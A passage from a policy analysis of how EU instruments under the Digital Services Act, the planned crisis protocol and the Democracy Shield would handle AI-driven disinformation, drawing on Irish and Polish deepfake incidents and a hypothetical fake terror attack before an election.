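The Commission first argues that existing structures for countering manipulation are fragmented. The EU already has a Rapid Alert System run by its diplomatic service, an internal Commission network against disinformation, a network of election authorities, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, and pre-election roundtables under the DSA. Some countries have their own bodies, such as Viginum in France and the Psychological Defence Agency in Sweden. The Commission says many of these structures cover only particular areas, use different methods and have limited links to the authorities that can act. But manipulation campaigns run across several platforms and countries at once, and the people behind them often hide their identity.

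This is a good argument for agreeing contacts and procedures in advance, but less clearly one for another instrument, since a protocol simply added to the existing instruments would increase the fragmentation. The Romanian case also suggests that communication was only part of the problem. A protocol could have got warnings to the right people sooner, but any change to TikTok's service would still have depended on the company's consent.

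*European Democracy Shield* (Bressanelli, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament's special committee on the subject, identifies elections as recurrent targets, with the risk peaking in the period before the vote. Election dates are usually known long in advance, so there is time to prepare. This also makes it more awkward that Article 48 does not mention elections, the most predictable occasion for using the protocol.

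The special committee wanted much firmer action than the Shield offered. It had existed since December 2024, and its rapporteur, the Swedish conservative Tomas Tobé, had proposed a European centre against foreign manipulation in April 2025, months before the Commission announced one (European Parliament, *European Democracy Shield (EDS)*). The committee's report, adopted on 23 June 2026, called for binding tools, stronger sanctions and a Centre with a legal mandate and its own budget (European Parliament, *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield*, 2026). Nathalie Loiseau, the committee's chair, warned that the Centre would be only symbolic without sufficient resources.

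Tobé argued that foreign operations are growing more sophisticated and that no member state can counter them effectively alone, as quoted in the EPP Group's *Europe’s democracies must fight back* (2026). Civil society groups had pushed for similar changes. In *The European Parliament’s Democracy Shield Report*, EPD, a network of organisations that support democracy, welcomes the committee's view that soft measures are insufficient and credits the groups' amendments with some of the changes.

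The full Parliament adopted the report on 15 September 2026 by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax (*Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”*, 2026). Mediafax presents Romania's annulled election as one of the arguments for stronger European defences. The vote puts political pressure on the Commission but does not bind it.

The fullest account of the report's demands on the protocol comes from an opponent, Alexandersson (2026), who wrote *EU:s demokratisköld* for the Swedish internet freedom group Femte juli six days before the vote. He wrote that the report welcomed the planned protocol and called for platforms to respond quickly to manipulation or election interference with "preventive and corrective measures", and for authorities to intervene quickly when platforms failed to comply. His list of the report's main demands, which he did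 not present as complete, does not mention Article 36. The plenary could still amend the text he described.

Article 48 cannot deliver all of that. The Commission cannot fine a very large service simply for breaking a promise in a voluntary protocol. Rapid intervention would have to come from the existing duties, interim measures or a crisis order, and a binding protocol would need new legislation. Members who want such a change could ask for it during the Commission's evaluation of the DSA, on which it must report by 17 November 2027.

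### The charge of censorship

Other critics object that the Shield already goes too far. Beata Szydło, who followed the file for the European Conservatives and Reformists, accepts that foreign interference is real. But in the ECR Group's *Szydło*, a statement issued after the committee vote, she warned that the cure might eventually prove "more dangerous than the disease itself" if the Commission ended up supervising national democracies. She wanted member states to keep control of elections and political debate.

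Alexandersson thinks it is natural to respond to undue influence, but asks what "preventive" intervention in the flow of information around sensitive political events would involve. His larger concern is that EU policy is moving from deciding which content platforms must remove to deciding which lawful content and sources they should promote. He also points out that the disinformation code began as a voluntary text and became much less voluntary once the Commission could use it as a benchmark in a system with very large fines.

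The DSA's wording gives both points some support. The first measure listed in Article 48 is the prominent display of information from the authorities. Few people would mind that in a flood or an epidemic, but it would be much more contentious in a dispute over an election, where the authorities may be a party to the argument. As for pressure, a company could decline to join a protocol, but the invitation would come from the regulator that supervises it. Article 35 also lists cooperation through crisis protocols among the possible ways to reduce systemic risks, and the independent auditors who examine very large services every year must check any commitments made under a protocol.

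But the safeguards address much of this criticism. None of the three listed measures requires a platform to remove lawful content. Recital 108 rules out using a protocol to impose a general duty to monitor what users post. The DSA's ordinary protections also continue to apply, so if a platform removes or demotes a user's post during a crisis, the user would normally get reasons and could complain. These protections do little, however, for someone who loses visibility only because the platform has promoted official sources.

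The arrangement is weaker on transparency. Article 36 requires the Commission to publish its decision, whereas Article 48 provides for a public report only after the crisis has ended and does not expressly require anyone to publish the protocol itself. The Commission could answer much of the criticism by publishing the protocol before its first use, along with the conditions for activating it and the names of the participants.

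## How would these instruments handle an information crisis driven by AI?

Neither the crisis response mechanism nor the planned protocol has a published procedure specific to AI. The European Commission's Democracy Shield lists deepfakes and amplification by AI and bots among the techniques of information manipulation. Its only reference to AI in the paragraph on the protocol is to include the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, among the laws that the protocol takes into account. The Commission separately plans to explore better detection and labelling of AI-generated content with the companies that signed the disinformation code.

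### Two incidents in late 2025

Days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed an AI-generated version of the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the fake Connolly also announced that the election was cancelled, and that the video urged her supporters not to vote. The bulletin imitated the public broadcaster RTÉ, and an account called RTÉ News AI posted it on Facebook. It stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views before Meta removed it, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). The video also circulated on X.

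Meta seems to have needed prompting. The Irish Times reports that the company acted after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted it, while the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake': Condemnation of AI video falsely showing Catherine Connolly ending campaign* mentions concerns raised by Ireland's Electoral Commission. Ireland's media regulator, also the country's Digital Services Coordinator, asked Meta what it had done and reminded it of its election duties under the DSA. A European Commission spokesman said the Commission knew of the video and was in touch with the Irish authorities (The National's *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race* (2025)). Connolly won, though that doesn't prove the video had no effect.

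In December 2025, when Poland had no imminent vote, a series of TikTok videos showed AI-generated young women calling for "Polexit", Poland's departure from the EU. One of the accounts had existed since May 2023, apparently under an English-speaking owner who posted entertainment. It took a Polish name only on 13 December. Polskie Radio reported that the videos had hundreds of thousands of views and targeted people aged 15 to 25.

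On 29 December, Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital affairs minister, sent Virkkunen his *Request to initiate proceedings concerning the TikTok platform* (2025), which asked for formal proceedings under the DSA. Reuters quotes him as calling the content a threat to "public order, information security, and the integrity of democratic processes". His wording is close to that of Article 36, but he was requesting ordinary enforcement. By the next day, a profile carrying such videos had disappeared from TikTok.

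The Commission asked Poland for material, and Standerski described this request as part of the preparations for proceedings (European Newsroom). In January 2026 the Commission was examining TikTok's compliance, according to heise online's *AI disinformation on TikTok*. But the Commission's list of its main enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no new proceedings against TikTok after December 2024. It does include several later sets of preliminary findings, but not their subjects.

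In both cases, the content that had drawn the most attention was gone before the Commission took any formal step. Informal contact with a platform can evidently work within a day, but it is less clear whether it would work against many copies at once. Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, compared tackling election deepfakes to "whack-a-mole" (RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*).

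### A hypothetical case: a false attack before a vote

Suppose a member state votes on a Sunday, with polling stations open from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. At 8 p.m. on Friday, 36 hours before they open, AI-made videos appear that show a terrorist attack at a railway station in the capital. No attack has taken place. The videos spread on two very large platforms and through the public channels of a smaller messaging service. A chatbot that searches the web starts repeating the story to people who ask whether it is safe to go out and vote.

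The two large platforms have to act first under their standing duties. The incident response mechanism in the Commission's 2024 election guidelines is meant for events that could significantly affect an election's outcome or turnout (EUbusiness), and a faked attack that frightens voters is an obvious example. The guidelines are not binding, but the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a company departing from them must show that its own measures are equally effective. By Friday night, both companies should have staff removing the videos under their own rules, labelling them or keeping them out of recommendations. If they took as long as Facebook did in Ireland, the original videos would be gone by about 8 a.m. on Saturday, but copies would probably still be circulating.

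Meanwhile, the police can deny the story, and the national coordinator can call the platforms. Fact-checkers can use the disinformation code's Rapid Response System, a channel for flagging urgent election content to participating platforms. If the videos break national law (some countries punish false alarms), an authority with the necessary powers could order their removal, including from the messaging service. The Commission could demand information or order platforms to preserve data that same night, but neither would slow the videos' spread. To impose interim measures, it would need to establish a prima facie infringement, which it could hardly do by Sunday.

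A voluntary protocol could make the response faster and broader. None exists yet, but if the Commission had finished one and the participants had rehearsed it, each company would have a named contact on duty on Friday evening. Within an hour or two, the platforms might be showing the police's denial at the top of search results and feeds across the country. This would probably help more than removing videos one by one, because people who came across a new copy could still see the denial. The messaging service could do the same in its public channels if it had joined. However, participants would have no legal duty to follow the protocol.

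Article 36 would be slower. If the Commission prepared its case and asked the Board for a recommendation at midnight on Friday, the coordinators would have until midnight on Sunday to vote, six hours after polling stations closed. Even if it had asked at 8 p.m., when the first video appeared, a vote that took the full 48 hours would end two hours after the polls closed.

The Board can be much quicker than that, and in December 2024 it met at a day's notice. But if it voted by noon on Saturday and the Commission adopted a decision that evening, the platforms would still be entitled to a reasonable period to comply, and they would choose the measures themselves. At best, the order would require them on polling day to do what their own staff should have been doing since Friday.

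| | Who acts | Likely speed | Services covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing duties | The platforms, with national authorities and fact-checkers pressing them | Hours | The two very large platforms; the chatbot only if it is designated and its duties have begun | Binding, but fines come much later |
| Voluntary protocol, if one existed | Authorities and participating companies | An hour or two, if well rehearsed | Every service that has joined | No direct penalty |
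| Article 36 | The Commission, after a Board vote | Saturday evening at best; after polling if the Board takes 48 hours | The same as under the standing duties | Binding order, backed by fines |

It is also doubtful that the threshold would be met. The DSA gives acts of terrorism as an example of a crisis, but an invented attack is not an act of terrorism. If the videos only frightened people into staying at home, they would damage the election but not obviously public security. The case would be much stronger if crowds fled stations, false reports tied up the emergency services, or people attacked a minority that the videos blamed. Public security would then be under threat in the ordinary sense, although the Commission would still need evidence that the threat was serious and affected a significant part of the EU.

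The 2024 guidelines list Articles 36 and 48 among the DSA obligations that "may be relevant for elections", in a passage that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* reproduces. The Commission therefore does not seem to rule out using the mechanism for elections, although guidelines cannot lower a threshold set in the law.

An order might be more useful after the vote if the videos had set off unrest or a run-off was due two weeks later. It would then have time to take effect, and the Commission could press the platforms to do better before any second round.

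### Messaging services and chatbots

The smaller messaging service falls outside Article 36 because the Commission has not designated it. A larger service could still be covered only in part. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026, but only for Channels, its public broadcast feature (Agence Europe's *WhatsApp named 26th ‘Very Large Online Platform’ by DSA*). The designation would not cover a frightening video that relatives forward to each other in private chats.

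On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, and in November it was still the only stand-alone one on the Commission's list. Other stand-alone assistants do not have the strictest duties, even if people often ask them about the news. A chatbot can also come under the rules as part of a larger service, as the Commission's investigation of Grok on X illustrates.

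Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI's new duties begin only in January 2027. Article 36 is in the same part of the law as those duties, so the Commission presumably could not issue OpenAI a crisis order over ChatGPT before then. A crisis protocol under Article 48 could include ChatGPT earlier, because that article also allows smaller search engines to take part and the Commission has treated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA's general rules since 2024.

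The designation leaves some doubt about which parts of ChatGPT it covers. The 159.1 million monthly users reported in the EU are people who use its search function, but many conversations involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the question is open.

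This matters less for breaking news, because a model cannot have learned about Friday evening's invented attack in its training. If it repeats the story, it has probably found it through a web search, which the designation clearly covers, or the user has pasted it in. However, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) cites a finding by the research group AI Forensics that poor coordination between the DSA and the AI Act leaves the search function without proper risk oversight.

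### Lawful falsehoods, unknown authors and true reports

A false video can be legal. Meta removed the Irish deepfake because it broke the company's rules on impersonation. Article 36 can apply to legal content too, since it concerns whether a service contributes to a threat.

The Polish videos show why this calls for care. Wanting to leave the EU is an ordinary political opinion. The videos were deceptive because their speakers were invented and possibly because their organiser was hidden. A platform can act against fake identities and coordinated accounts without taking a position on Polexit, and a protocol limited to such behaviour would be much easier to defend against the charge of censorship.

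Finding the organiser is harder. The Polish government's spokesman said there was "no doubt" that the campaign was Russian disinformation and pointed to Russian syntax in some of the spoken texts, which is a clue but doesn't prove who made the videos. Standerski was more cautious in a public statement, saying that the scale might suggest an organised campaign. Notes from Poland's *Poland calls for EU action against AI-generated TikTok videos calling for Polexit* (2025) reports both statements.

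In the hypothetical case, investigators would be unlikely to identify those responsible by Sunday, but Article 36 would not require the Commission to name them. The protocol could lose this advantage if participants had to establish foreign involvement before activating it. The scale and likely harm of an incident would make a better trigger, since the Commission says such operations are difficult to attribute.

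The most dangerous mistake would be to suppress reports of a real attack, since removing everything could hide warnings that people needed. Real attacks also begin with shaky clips and confused accounts, and on Friday evening a platform might have no reliable way to tell real reports from fake ones. In *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, McSherry (2026) argues that perfect moderation at scale is impossible but that powerful platforms still have to try to get reasonably close.

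That is a good reason to start with measures that platforms can easily reverse. They could stop recommending unverified clips to new audiences, link to information from the police, and leave the posts up until the facts are clearer. This approach depends on the police answering quickly and honestly. It would also leave some false videos online for longer, which seems acceptable in the first hours. Pressure from a regulator could push companies to remove posts instead, because leaving up a fake would look worse to the Commission than taking down a genuine eyewitness video that few people had seen.

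### What the revised election guidelines and AI labels add

The 2024 guidelines already recommended making AI-generated content identifiable, for example through watermarks (The Decoder). The Commission published a draft revision on 10 November 2026 and took comments until 23 November. It does not appear to have adopted the revision by early December, though the European Board for Digital Services expected it to before the end of the year.

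Under the European Commission's draft revised election guidelines, platforms should label deepfakes clearly, keep the label attached when users share them, and quickly take down illegal deepfakes of candidates. Platforms should also spot suspicious trends before the trends go viral and test their algorithms for manipulation before every national election. Candidates would get dedicated channels to the platforms, and platforms would report on their measures within 30 days of a vote. The Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* describes the text as content-neutral, with no request to delete lawful content.

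These changes suit the Irish case well because Connolly's campaign would have had a direct line to Meta, which might have saved several of those 12 hours. No candidate appears in the false attack, so the plan to spot trends early would matter more there. The Commission's summary of the draft does not mention a new incident response procedure. The revised guidelines would still be recommendations for very large services and would not affect the smaller messaging service.

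The AI Act's labelling duties apply more widely, because they fall on both providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and deployers, the people or organisations that use them. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that generate content have had to make their output machine-detectable where the law requires it. Deployers have to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) lists exceptions that include artistic and satirical works.

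Someone who faked a video of an attack to disrupt an election would not label it. The machine-readable mark is more promising. If the video came from a commercial generator and the mark survived, a platform could detect the mark and label the video automatically within minutes. But Kovalchuk notes that taking a screenshot or re-saving the file can be enough to break the chain of provenance, and that someone running a modified open-weight model on private machines is practically beyond the Act's reach.

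Labels are also becoming very common. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, according to Scott and Jahangir. Viewers can learn from a label how a clip was made, but not whether the event in it happened. A frightened voter on Saturday morning would still need the police to say that the station was safe.
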